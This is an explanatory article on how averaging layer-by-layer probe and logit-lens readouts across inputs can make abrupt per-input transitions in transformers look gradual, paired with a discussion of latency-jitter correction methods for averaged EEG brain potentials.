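# Averaging over inputs when transformers are probed layer by layer: how differences in depth blur sharp transitions

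## What an averaged layer curve shows and what it hides

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, passes text through a stack of layers (twelve in a small model, 96 in GPT-3), each of which revises the model's internal state. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these networks, including where in the stack the answer to a question appears, or where true sentences can first be distinguished from false ones. They usually measure the internal state after every layer for hundreds or thousands of inputs, then plot the average measurement against the layer number to produce an averaged layer curve.

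Averaged layer curves often climb smoothly. The climb may reflect gradual construction across layers, but the average also climbs smoothly if each input changes abruptly and different inputs change at different layers. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces this problem with averaging to the 1930s, when Krechevsky objected that only the study of single animals gives valid information about how an organism behaves. Neuroscientists call a closely related problem latency jitter, the variation from trial to trial in when a brain response occurs.

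### The residual stream and how researchers read it

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position the model carries a running vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the residual stream. A layer computes an update from it (drawing on other token positions too, through a mechanism known as attention) and adds the update back in:

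state after layer l = state after layer l − 1 + update from layer l

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Information that a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so it is natural for a single input to show a lasting switch from "absent" to "present". Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components delete information by writing the negative of what they read, so some information may appear for only a few layers.

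The most common way to read the stream is with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to recover one piece of information from the activations (the internal numbers) at one layer. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and saw classes become steadily easier to separate with depth. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) follows a typical modern recipe. It records the residual-stream vector after a given layer, averages it over the last eight tokens of the prompt, fits a logistic regression, and repeats this for all the other layers. The score depends only on how far the vector extends along one direction in the space of activations, so movement at right angles to that direction doesn't change the score, however large it is.

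The logit lens is a different kind of readout that needs no training. A transformer's final step is to multiply its last vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an intermediate layer to see which token the model would predict there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and found that GPT-2's intermediate guesses converge gradually on the final output, often coming close to it long before the last layer. One exception was a passage that repeated a phrase ending in the rare word "plasma". The model predicted the repeat correctly, but the word became its top guess only in the very last layers.

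The logit lens has known faults. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it assumes an intermediate vector is already in the format the output step requires, and that it finds a correlation, which does not establish that the model uses the information. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that the top-ranked token at layer 10 may lose that rank in later layers, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

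Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the format problem. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input token at more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies an affine correction (multiplication by a matrix, plus a constant vector) before the unembedding. They train a separate correction for each layer to match the model's final output as closely as possible. With the tuned lens, GPT-Neo-2.7B gives readable predictions well before layer 21. Part of an answer's apparent lateness can therefore come from the lens, even before any averaging.

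An averaged curve combines the readouts from many inputs at each layer. For multiple-choice questions with four options, *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks the four answer tokens by their logit-lens scores at each layer and computes the share of questions on which the correct one comes first. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) instead use a graded score, the tuned-lens probability of the model's final answer. They track this probability through the layers for each question and average the trajectories over questions from eleven datasets, separately for correctly and incorrectly answered questions.

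*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) plots accuracy by layer for two models, counting a layer as correct on an input if the model's final top token is among that layer's top three candidates. In Kimi-Audio, accuracy is zero until layer 19, rises sharply at layer 21 and soon nears 100%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it reaches 40% in the middle layers and then climbs steadily from layer 21 onward. Qwen2.5-Omni may settle its predictions more gradually, but the same curve would result if it settled each one as suddenly as Kimi-Audio does, at depths that vary more from one input to the next.

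### Why abrupt changes average to a smooth curve

The claim is easy to derive. Take a readout that gives every input a score at every layer, and suppose that:

1. Every input starts at score a and ends at score a + b.
2. Input i makes the whole change at a single layer tᵢ, its transition depth.
3. Transition depths differ from input to input.

At layer l, an input has made its change if tᵢ is l or less. Inputs that have changed contribute a + b each to the average, and the others contribute a. Therefore

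average at layer l = a + b·F(l)

where F(l) is the share of inputs with a transition depth of l or less, in other words the cumulative distribution of the transition depths. The height b of the change survives in this expression and its abruptness does not. The shape of the curve comes entirely from the way the depths scatter.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and each input makes its transition within a single layer, with transition depths that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation (SD) of 4. The averaged curve reaches 10% of its total rise just before layer 13 and 90% just after layer 23, a span of about 10.3 layers. At its steepest point, around layer 18, it gains only about 10% of the total rise per layer. A researcher with only this curve might well report that the model computes the answer between layers 13 and 23, with layer 18 at the centre, even though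 nine inputs in ten make their transition at a layer other than 18.

Under these assumptions, the curve's gain from one layer to the next, divided by b, is exactly the share of inputs that change at that layer. The differences between successive points therefore form a histogram of transition depths, and the curve's halfway point is the median depth. These describe the collection of inputs, so switching to an easier dataset may shift them all even if the model handles each input the same way as before. Scatter on this scale is plausible. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports, in its layer-by-layer table for a twelve-layer model, that correct next-token predictions first reach the top rank at every depth, with no layer accounting for more than 6.2% of the tokens.

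Differences in how far the inputs rise matter little. If the size of the rise is unrelated to its depth, b becomes the average size. If the two are correlated, for instance because inputs that change late also change most, the curve weights each input by its rise, so the late ones affect it more.

In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated the effect of averaging with learners instead of layers. They created 50 hypothetical participants who each worked through 100 blocks of six trials. Each participant jumped from roughly chance accuracy to near-perfect accuracy between two blocks, and the block of the jump followed a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and an SD of 32. Averaging the results block by block produces a gentle slope that suggests gradual learning, although Smith and Ell remark that this is "what no participant was doing".

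Averaging attention patterns over inputs can produce a pattern with properties that the individual patterns lack, even though differences in depth play no part. An attention pattern records how much weight a layer gives to each token when it updates another. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) tests whether such patterns satisfy a mathematical condition, first for each input and then for the average over all inputs. In the image model ViT-B/16, the averaged pattern satisfies the condition at layers 7 to 11, though between 27% and 88% of the individual images fail it at those layers. At layer 8 of the language model RoBERTa, the averaged pattern fails although 509 of the 512 sequences pass. The averaged patterns are also more uniform than the individual ones, much as an averaged layer curve is smoother than the curves for individual inputs.

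### Signals that come and go

The discussion so far has assumed that information stays in the residual stream once it appears. Some information should appear and then disappear, such as an intermediate result that later layers use and then remove. Averaging distorts these temporary signals more than it distorts lasting ones.

Suppose the signal in each input forms a bell-shaped bump across layers, always with the same height and an SD of 1.5 layers, which makes it about 3.5 layers wide at half its height. The centres of the bumps scatter across inputs as before, with an SD of 4 layers. The average is also bell-shaped, and because variances add, its SD is √(1.5² + 4²), or about 4.3 layers. Averaging bumps of equal area preserves that area, so the wider average has a lower peak, at 1.5/4.3, or about 35%, of the height that the signal reaches in every input.

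Averaging has turned a strong, brief signal into a faint one about ten layers wide. The averaged step curve eventually reaches its full height, but the averaged bump never does. A researcher who looks for scores above half the single-input peak would find the signal in every input but at no layer of the average. Summing the score over all layers gives a better idea of how much signal there is, but doesn't show where it is. Even the sum fails for a signal that rises above its baseline and then dips equally far below it, because the rise and the dip cancel within each input. Averaging flattens such a signal too, since the rises of some inputs overlap with the dips of others.

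### What a probe's accuracy averages over

Accuracy is a peculiar score, because no single input has an accuracy of 72.5%. On one input a probe is right or wrong, and the percentage comes into being only with the average. Suppose that at some layer a fraction p of the inputs has made the transition, that the probe is right with probability A on those, and that it guesses on the rest. Then

accuracy = p·A + (1 − p)·chance

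For a yes-or-no question, chance accuracy is 50%. If A is 95% and half the inputs have made the transition, accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%. Replacing p with F(l) gives the earlier result, with a equal to chance and b equal to A minus chance.

A weak signal in every input could also produce the 72.5%. If the probe's scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, 95% accuracy requires the two centres to lie about 3.3 SDs apart, and 72.5% requires about 1.2. So a signal a little over a third as strong, present in all inputs, gives the same average accuracy as a full-strength signal present in half of them. The probe would then be mediocre on every input, rather than almost completely trustworthy on some and useless on the rest.

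The formula treats A as fixed, but in practice A varies somewhat because the researcher also trains the probe on the mixture. The effect is milder when inputs that have not yet changed carry no trace of the information and so contribute only noise. Suppose the probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes this as one of two prominent ways to find such a direction. The direction will still be correct on average, but less precise. With half the inputs contributing signal, the probe needs roughly four times as many examples for the same precision. At early layers, where p is small, a probe with limited training data may therefore do badly even on the inputs that have changed, and its curve will lag behind F.

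The problem is worse when both groups of inputs carry the information but in different directions. The best-studied example is statements with and without "not". *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that the activations of affirmative statements separate into true and false along one direction and those of negated statements along another. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured a cosine of −0.415 between the two directions in small language models, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. A probe fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. These scores are areas under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly drawn true statement gets a higher score than a randomly drawn false one. Guessing would therefore score 0.5, and 0.079 means that the probe ranked about 92% of the negated pairs in the wrong order.

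What happens when one probe trains on both? For the difference-of-averages probe the answer takes one line, provided each group contains as many true statements as false ones. If a fraction p of the training inputs belongs to the group with direction d₁ and the rest to the group with direction d₂, the probe's direction is p·d₁ + (1 − p)·d₂. Take d₁ and d₂ to be equally long and put in the cosine of −0.415. With equal shares, each group keeps about 54% of the separation that it would show along its own direction. As one group's share grows, the other group's separation shrinks, reaches zero when the majority makes up about 71% of the training set, and beyond that turns negative. The probe then gets the minority backwards while its overall accuracy looks respectable. (This is arithmetic on the reported cosine. Nobody measured it.)

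Other training methods can do better than a weighted blend. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also fitted a general direction, which separated the negated statements with a score of 0.954. A probe trained on enough examples of both kinds may find such a compromise, though its direction need not be the one in which either group varies most.

Applying results on affirmative and negated statements to inputs that change format at early or late layers is an argument by analogy, though it has some support. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4. The same probes got almost all negated facts wrong from layer 4 to layer 10 and worked well on them only in the middle layers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared probes for a model's preferences across depth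 and found that the directions from layers 2 to 17 are nearly at right angles to those from layers 29 to 59. Probes from one block did poorly on activations from the other. If inputs change from an early format to a late one at different depths, a probe at some layer in between has to train on both formats at once. If the two formats' directions are at right angles and each format accounts for half the inputs, a difference-of-averages probe would keep about 71% of each group's separation. The tuned lens may have the same problem, since it fits a single correction per layer to all inputs.

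Many studies report only the layer with the best accuracy. That layer is still chosen from accuracy averaged over inputs, and the choice can be quite unstable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* chose the best layer eight times for each family of models, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. The best layer ranged from 12 to 23 for one family based on Llama 8B, and from 27 to 45 for one based on Qwen 14B. Differences in depth between the groups of prompts would produce this variation, but so would a curve with a long flat top, where sampling noise determines which layer scores best. The reported choices are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

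### Telling steps from a shared ramp

Steps at scattered depths give an average of a + b·F(l). Suppose instead that every input follows the same slow rise, with a score of a + b·F(l) at layer l. The average is then a + b·F(l) as well. The two cases match at every layer, and no amount of extra data will pull the averaged curves apart. The single inputs, however, look nothing alike. In the 32-layer example, with a = 0 and b = 1:

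| Layer | Average score | Steps at scattered depths | One shared ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 2% of inputs at 1, the rest at 0 | every input at 0.02 |
| 14 | 0.16 | 16% at 1, the rest at 0 | every input at 0.16 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 50% at 1, the rest at 0 | every input at 0.50 |
| 22 | 0.84 | 84% at 1, the rest at 0 | every input at 0.84 |
| 26 | 0.98 | 98% at 1, the rest at 0 | every input at 0.98 |

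For graded scores, such as a logit or a probe's raw output, the test is therefore to plot the distribution of scores across inputs at one layer in the middle of the rise. If each input jumps at its own layer, the distribution has two peaks, one at the starting level and one at the final level. If all inputs rise gradually together, it has a single peak in between. At later layers, the two peaks should stay in place as inputs move from the lower to the upper, whereas the single peak moves up.

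With normally distributed noise of the same SD, two equally large groups merge into one peak unless their means are more than two SDs apart, so a readout with a small b may show one peak under either account. The variance is then a better way to distinguish them. Under steps, it equals the noise variance plus b²·F(l)·(1 − F(l)), so it is highest in the middle of the rise and falls again by the end. Under a shared ramp, it stays at the noise variance throughout.

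The distribution of scores across inputs can also have two peaks when no single input changes sharply. If the model never solves half the items in a dataset, there will be two peaks at the last layer and at many earlier ones, however gradually the solved items change. Converting logits to probabilities also bunches values near 0 and 1. A logit that rises steadily from −6 to 6 becomes a probability that stays near 0, rises quickly, and then stays near 1, so it is safer to test for two peaks in the logits.

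Right-or-wrong scores from a single layer cannot show whether each input switches in one clean step. If 70% of inputs are right at a layer, the variance of the scores is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whether 70% of the inputs have switched for good or every input has a 70% chance of being right at that layer. Following each input up through the layers and counting how often it changes between right and wrong can help. With clean steps, the count is one. If correctness is instead an independent draw at each layer, with probability F(l), inputs flip back and forth throughout the middle of the network. Treating depth as continuous, the expected number of changes is 2·SD/√π, which is about 4.5 in the example (summing over the 32 separate layers gives slightly more).

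Results at neighbouring layers are not independent, because the layers share most of the residual stream. If the readout is right for an input at layer 17, it will probably be right at layer 18 for that reason alone, so even a slow, noisy ramp may produce only two or three changes between right and wrong. Conversely, a real step can flicker for a layer or two around the switch. It therefore helps to record two depths for each input: the first-hit layer, where the readout first gives the target answer, and the lock-in layer, from which it gives the final answer at every later layer. When the final answer is the target, the two layers coincide for a clean step, and the gap between them measures the flicker.

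Even when the right-or-wrong score changes only once across the layers, the change inside the model may be gradual. Suppose the right answer's lead over its nearest rival grows slowly in every input and passes zero once, at a depth that differs from input to input. The score will then change exactly once for each input, though nothing abrupt has happened inside the model. A count of one can therefore rule out inputs that waver at random from layer to layer, but testing whether the change is sudden requires measuring the size of the lead at each layer.

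Most real cases probably fall between the two pure types, with each input changing over a few layers and the starting layer varying between inputs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, analyze this general case over the course of training instead of across layers. A language model's average loss (its prediction error) falls very smoothly during training. The researchers followed the loss of individual tokens in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that a typical token's loss stays on a plateau, drops over a short stretch and settles on a lower plateau. When they shifted the tokens so that the drops coincided, the drops had much the same shape. The slope of the average loss is then the distribution of drop times, blurred by this shared shape, and a slope reconstructed this way closely matched the measured one. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld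 and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, reach a related result by grouping examples whose loss changes together, which reveals sudden improvements hidden in the overall loss.

Nothing in the algebra depends on the axis being training time, so it should apply to depth as well. If all inputs share one shape of change, and its width has nothing to do with its depth, the variances add:

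(width of the averaged rise)² = (scatter of transition depths)² + (width of each input's own change)²

with every width given as an SD. The averaged rise in the example has an SD of 4. It could come from a scatter of 4 with perfect steps, from a scatter of 0 with ramps of SD 4, or from about 2.8 of each. The average fixes the sum and leaves the split open. It does set a ceiling on both parts, though, which is why a sharp average says more than a smooth one. The jump in Kimi-Audio's curve at layer 21 is possible only if most inputs there change quickly and at nearly the same depth. The slow climb of Qwen2.5-Omni allows any split at all.

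The most direct way to find the split is to locate the change in each case, shift the cases until the changes line up, and only then average, as Wang and colleagues did. Smith and Ell did this with people learning to sort images by a simple rule. They aligned participants on the block where each began a sustained run of at least 83% correct, and average accuracy then rose by 0.40 from one block to the next. They recognised that part of such a jump could be an artefact, because a good block just before the run would have counted as its start, and the blocks in the run cannot be bad. They simulated 676 kinds of learner with known true accuracies to measure the distortion, and concluded that it was negligible for jumps as large as the human one.

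Aligning inputs by layer can produce a sharp transition that is entirely an artefact. If a researcher aligns inputs on their lock-in layer and then averages whether the readout gives the final answer, the result is 0% at the layer before and 100% from that layer on. This follows from the definition of the lock-in layer, whatever the underlying process. The aligned average therefore has to use a different score from the one that set the alignment.

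## Averaged brain potentials and the correction of latency jitter

Neuroscientists have aligned trials before averaging them since at least the 1960s. The brain responses they study are usually too faint to see in a single trial, and the timing of the later ones varies from trial to trial. Aligning trials carries the same risk of artefacts as aligning inputs on the lock-in layer.

### Why researchers average dozens of trials

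Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The response to one event, such as a face appearing on a screen, measures only a few microvolts, and the signal from the brain's other activity is much larger. In *Estimating the Event-Related Potential from Few EEG Trials*, Nørskov, Jørgensen and colleagues (2025) used single trials as estimates of a person's average response and found a squared error about 18 times that of a flat line at zero.

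Researchers therefore present the event many times, cut out the stretch of recording around each presentation, and average the stretches to get the event-related potential (ERP). An ERP typically combines 30 to 60 trials, according to *Reconstructing ERP amplitude effects after compensating for trial-to-trial latency jitter* (Ouyang, Sommer and Zhou, 2016). Averaging divides noise that varies independently from trial to trial by the square root of the number of trials, so 36 trials reduce it to a sixth.

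The peaks and troughs of an ERP are called its components, and most are named for their polarity and their rough timing or order. The N170 is a negative trough about 170 milliseconds (ms) after a face appears. The P3, or P300, is a broad positive peak about 300 to 400 ms after an event, and some researchers treat it as an index of decision-making.

Averaging assumes that every trial contains the same response at the same delay, plus noise with a mean of zero. Early responses to sights and sounds come close to this. The P3 often does not, since its timing depends partly on how long the person takes to evaluate the stimulus. Write the recording on trial i as

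xᵢ(t) = s(t − τᵢ) + noise

where s is the response and τᵢ is its delay on that trial. Averaging many trials removes the noise and leaves s smeared over the distribution of delays. As with temporary signals across layers, the peak becomes lower and wider but keeps its area.

### When a timing difference looks like a difference in strength

Most ERP studies compare conditions or groups, and jitter can hide a real difference between them. Ouyang and colleagues simulated a component as half a sine wave lasting 300 ms. If its peak time varies with an SD of 80 ms, the averaged peak is only about 72% as high as the peak in each trial. If the true heights in two conditions are 10 and 11 and both have the same jitter, the difference between the averaged peaks shrinks from 1 to 0.72. In the simulation, which had 20 participants and 100 trials per condition, enough jitter made the real difference statistically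 undetectable. Realigning the trials recovered it for some combinations of jitter and noise.

Jitter can also make equally strong responses look different once they are averaged. Suppose the component reaches a height of 10 in every trial of both conditions, but its timing has an SD of 40 ms in one and 80 ms in the other. The averaged peaks are then about 9.2 and 7.2, and a researcher would naturally report a response about a fifth weaker in the condition with more jitter. In studies of schizophrenia, patients show a smaller averaged P3 than healthy people, but their reaction times also vary more, so Ouyang and colleagues suspect that jitter accounts for part of the gap.

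One partial remedy is to measure the mean voltage over a long window instead of the peak height, since jitter preserves the area under the waveform. But the window has to contain the earliest and latest responses, and a window that long will usually include neighbouring components, some with the opposite polarity.

Scatter in latency distorts the apparent start and end of a response as well as its height. The average starts to rise with the earliest trials and returns to baseline only with the latest, so more scatter makes a response seem to start earlier and finish later, even if its typical timing has not changed.

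### Shifting each trial to its best match

If participants press a button, the easiest correction is to align the trials to the press. This sharpens activity tied to the response but blurs activity tied to the stimulus in the average. It doesn't help with components whose timing follows neither the stimulus nor the press, and many experiments require no immediate response.

Woody (1967), in *Characterization of an adaptive filter for the analysis of variable latency neuroelectric signals*, estimated the delay from the brain signal itself. Harris and Woody (1969), in *Use of an adaptive filter to characterize signal-noise relationships*, describe the core of the method as cross-correlating each recorded response with a template. In its usual form the template m(t) starts out as the ordinary average. For each trial, the filter tries a range of shifts u and computes

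match(u) = sum over t of xᵢ(t + u) · m(t)

The method shifts each trial in time to best match a template, averages the shifted trials to make a new template, and repeats until the shifts stop changing. The first template is blurred, but even a rough alignment to it gives a sharper average, which allows a better alignment on the next pass.

Apart from effects at the ends of the recording, each pass can only improve the overall agreement between the trials and the template, so the procedure converges. It may converge on the wrong shifts, because it gives chance agreement in the noise the same weight as agreement in the signal.

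The filter works very well when its assumptions hold. Nørskov and colleagues tested their version on 50 simulated trials in which a P300-like peak fell anywhere between 300 and 500 ms, with moderate noise and a drifting baseline. The estimated delays correlated at 0.995 with the true ones, with a typical error of slightly under 6 ms. The test was easy because the only other component was a trough exactly 100 ms before the peak, so a single shift could align the whole response.

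Real trials contain several components whose delays vary separately. Shifting a trial to align its P3 also moves its early visual response, which was already aligned with the stimulus, and so blurs that response in the average. Ouyang and colleagues point out that every method with a single alignment per trial sharpens one component while blurring the others.

### Giving each component its own alignment

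Residue iteration decomposition (RIDE), which Ouyang, Sommer, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids this trade-off by separating the components before aligning them. It treats each trial as the sum of three waveforms. S keeps time with the stimulus and R with the response. C, the central waveform, has a delay of its own on each trial and usually captures the P3. The experimenter knows the stimulus and response times, so RIDE has to estimate the three shapes and the delays of C:

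1. Make an initial estimate of C's delay on each trial with Woody's method. RIDE averages the match over all electrodes and smooths it, keeping only frequencies below 3 Hz.
2. Set all three waveforms to zero. To estimate S, subtract the current C and R from every trial, align the remainders on the stimulus and take their median at each time point. Estimate C and R in the same way, each aligned on its own times, and repeat until the shapes hardly change.
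3. Subtract S and R from each trial and match the remainder against C, which gives better delays for C.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new delays, and stop when both the delays and the shapes have settled.

RIDE then places each of the three waveforms at its median time and adds them. The reconstructed ERP approximates a typical trial without the noise. RIDE's advantage over Woody's filter comes from step 3, which stops a strong visual response from influencing the estimated delay of the P3.

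Ouyang and colleagues applied RIDE to five published datasets. The largest peaks grew by about 2 µV on average. Already clear differences between conditions became larger in a face-recognition task and in a task where participants counted coloured discs, but little changed in a task about conflict between a stimulus and the required response.

The correction helped most clearly in the reading data. Eighteen Chinese speakers read normal sentences and sentences that violated both grammar and meaning, with 40 trials of each kind. The difference between the two kinds in the P600, a late positive component linked to language processing, was barely significant in the ordinary averages but highly significant after correction.

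In the word recognition task, 23 German speakers decided whether strings of letters were real words. Ordinary averages showed a significant difference in a late positive component between positive and negative words, but the difference was no longer significant after correction with RIDE. The estimated delays of C varied significantly more for negative words (SD 122.3 ms) than for positive ones (SD 109.3 ms). For a half sine wave of 300 ms, that much extra jitter would lower the averaged peak by about 8%.

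Ouyang and colleagues conclude that jitter largely produced the original difference. That is plausible, but the estimated SDs include estimation error as well as true jitter. If negative words really evoked a weaker C, RIDE would locate it less accurately, and the estimated delays would vary more for that reason alone.

RIDE's three waveforms are a simplification. C may contain several parts that move independently, and RIDE can separate them only if their shapes differ enough. For the reading data, Ouyang and colleagues used two central waveforms and no R. The researcher also has to choose the time window to search for each component, usually by inspecting the average, which makes the result somewhat subjective.

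Ouyang and colleagues recommend leaving small early components aligned on the stimulus, because these components resemble the brain's background alpha waves so closely that their estimated delays would be nearly arbitrary. The method is best suited to large, slow components, which also jitter most.

### Memory in older adults

Murray, Ouyang and Donaldson (2019), in *Compensation of Trial-to-Trial Latency Jitter Reveals the Parietal Retrieval Success Effect*, used RIDE to investigate a disagreement in research on ageing. When young adults recall something, the ERP over the parietal region, towards the back of the head, is more positive between about 500 and 800 ms. Murray, Donaldson and colleagues had found that this parietal effect grows with the accuracy of the memory and is absent when people guess. Some studies of older adults also found the effect, but others did not. Reaction times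 become more variable with age, so it seemed possible that jitter was hiding the effect in those other studies.

They tested 21 people from a group aged 60 to 78. Each participant studied 240 words, in blocks of 20, with every word paired with a position on a circle. At test the word appeared for a second, followed by a one-second blank, and the participant then clicked on the remembered position. Murray and colleagues sorted the trials by the size of the error:

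| Trials | Error | Mean number per person |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | up to 10° | 44 |
| Low accuracy | 11° to 35° | 45 |
| Guesses | 36° to 90° | 55 |
| Baseline | over 90° | 75 |

The parietal effect is the difference from the baseline trials, in which the click landed in the wrong half of the circle. Because the response came after the period of interest, RIDE needed only S and C.

In the ordinary averages, the overall effect for high-accuracy trials was not significant (F = 3.37, reported as p = 0.07), though the difference varied significantly between electrode sites. Low-accuracy trials showed no effect. After RIDE, the F value rose to a significant 6.45 for high-accuracy trials and to 4.32 for low-accuracy trials, while guesses still showed no effect.

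The guesses are a useful control because they went through the same correction as the accurate trials. If the correction created parietal effects indiscriminately, it should have produced one for the guesses too. The low-accuracy result is weaker than it looks, because an F value with one and 20 degrees of freedom must reach 4.35 to be significant at the 5% level. Some participants also contributed few trials. The smallest high-accuracy set had about 20, whereas Murray and colleagues cite earlier tests in which RIDE worked reliably with 30 to 40 per condition.

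In older adults, the evidence that the effect grows with accuracy is also weaker than the evidence that it exists. A direct comparison of high-accuracy and low-accuracy trials found no overall difference, only one that depended on the electrode site. In a finer analysis, Murray and colleagues grouped the errors into steps of 10° and averaged over participants. Error size accounted for 59% of the variance in the parietal effect over the left hemisphere and 47% over the right. These percentages describe a handful of group averages, so they don't show how closely error size and the effect are related in any one person.

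Murray and colleagues had a reason to expect jitter before they looked at the data. They warn against turning to RIDE afterwards to strengthen a visible effect or find one that is not there.

### Stretching trials instead of shifting them

Shifting a slow trial is the wrong correction if the gaps between its components grow along with the delays. Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for this by stretching some parts of a trial and compressing others. Speech researchers have long used it to match recordings of the same words spoken at different speeds.

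Molina, Tardón and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced average for event-related potential analysis using dynamic time warping*, adapted the technique to ERPs. Their method takes the ordinary average r as its reference. It then builds a table with a cell for every pairing of a time point i in the reference with a time point j in the trial, and fills each cell with the difference in voltage:

cost(i, j) = |r(i) − x(j)|

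The algorithm finds the path with the lowest total cost from the cell where both signals begin to the cell where both end. Each step moves forward by one time point in the reference, the trial or both. The path therefore matches each time point in the reference to one or more time points in the trial.

Ordinary DTW can make a trial longer than the reference, and trials of unequal length cannot be averaged point by point. Molina and colleagues therefore delete the steps that advance only the trial, and if the result is too short, they repeat its last value. The warped trials look jagged, so a low-pass filter removes the spurious high frequencies before the final averaging.

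In EEG recorded while people heard spoken words, the method raised the P200, a positive peak at about 200 ms, by 26% at one electrode, from 12.0 to 15.1 µV. Without the filter the peak reached 17.1 µV, but part of that height came from the jaggedness.

DTW assumes that all trials pass through the same stages in the same order, and that similar voltages mark the same stage. A burst of noise with the right voltage can therefore match the reference as well as the true peak. The path must also begin and end at fixed corners, which limits correction near the edges, and the warped trials do vary more there. DTW fits an entire path to each trial instead of the single number used by Woody's filter, so it has many more ways to fit noise. Removing jitter should make the peak taller, but some of the 26% gain could come from chance matches.

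### Scoring the methods on held-out trials

Nørskov and colleagues compared these corrections in ERP CORE, a public dataset with recordings from 40 people and seven ERP components. They split each person's trials into random halves, estimated the ERP from one half and compared it with the ordinary average of the other. The comparison included their own method, EEG2ERP, a neural network that learns from other people's data to turn an average of a few trials into an average of many. Scores are R² values, for which 100% is a perfect prediction and 0% is no better than a flat line at zero. On the eight people held back for testing, the results were:

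| Method | Five trials | All trials in the half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | −382% | 34% |
| Woody's filter | −424% | −11% |
| RIDE | −352% | −30% |
| Time-warped average | −125% | 51% |
| EEG2ERP | 32% | 48% |

With all the trials in a half, Woody's filter and RIDE did worse than no correction. However, as Nørskov and colleagues acknowledge, the target is an ordinary average and so contains jitter itself. If RIDE recovered the true single-trial response perfectly, its peak would be taller and narrower than the target's, and the score would count the difference as error. RIDE could also have got the same score by fitting noise. A faulty implementation is unlikely to be the reason for the poor score, because in the simulation where Nørskov and colleagues knew the true delays, RIDE's estimates of those delays correlated with the true values at 0.998.

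The comparison is better evidence about predicting an ordinary average from few trials, where EEG2ERP clearly performs best. But because it is trained on ordinary averages, it learns to reproduce their blur. Nørskov and colleagues report only modest gains in estimating latency and suggest aligning the trials before passing them to the network.

The success of DTW shows that alignment need not score badly, but DTW does not always beat the ordinary average. When Nørskov and colleagues drew the trials in chronological order instead of at random, the ordinary average scored 60.7% with all trials and the time-warped average 59.9%. In a separate set of magnetic recordings of brain activity, the ordinary average scored 55.5% and the time-warped average 44.2%. Part of DTW's advantage with few trials probably comes from suppressing noise. With five trials, the ordinary average gave a P3 peak of 15.2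 µV and the time-warped average one of 10.9 µV, close to the 10.2 µV published for the full dataset. Warping lowered this peak but raised the P200 in the data of Molina and colleagues.

### How alignment makes a peak out of noise

The main objection to all these methods is that they can produce a peak when the trials contain no signal. Suppose each of 100 trials consists of 32 independent values from a standard normal distribution. The ordinary average of these trials is nearly flat, with random fluctuations of about 0.1 SD. But if we shift every trial so that its highest value falls at the same position, the average at that position includes only maxima. This produces a sharp peak about 2.07 SD high, the expected maximum of 32 standard normal values, with values close to zero on either side.

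With 10,000 trials the peak is still 2.1 SD high, and the researcher can only measure it more precisely. Woody's filter looks for the best match to a template instead of the highest value, so if the template is shaped like a P3, pure noise tends to look like a P3 after alignment.

This problem is much smaller when the signal is strong. If each trial also contains a true peak of 4 SD at a random position, aligning on the maximum gives an averaged peak of 4.02, almost exactly right. But if the true peak is only 1 SD high, the aligned average reaches 2.16, barely above the 2.07 produced by noise alone. Alignment is therefore least reliable when the signal is weak, which is also when researchers have the most to gain from it.

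Limiting the range of shifts makes the false peak smaller, because there are fewer positions where noise can produce a high value. Reducing the number of independent positions from 32 to eight lowers the expected maximum from 2.1 to 1.4 SD. This is one reason to fix a narrow time window in advance. Smoothing the match, as RIDE does, also reduces the number of independent positions.

Another safeguard is to estimate the shifts from one signal and measure the peak in another, for example by using different electrodes for each. The separation would be incomplete, because nearby electrodes pick up much of the same noise. Splitting the trials into halves doesn't separate the two steps, because each trial's shift still has to be estimated from that trial. RIDE applies one set of delays to the whole scalp, which makes it harder for noise at a single electrode to determine them, but it estimates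 the delays from the same electrodes it averages.

Ouyang and colleagues tested RIDE for false positives. They mixed the trials from two conditions, divided them at random into two new sets, ran RIDE and tested for a difference, repeating the procedure 100,000 times. They also generated 100,000 datasets of pure noise with a frequency spectrum like that of EEG. Significant differences were no more frequent than expected by chance in either case.

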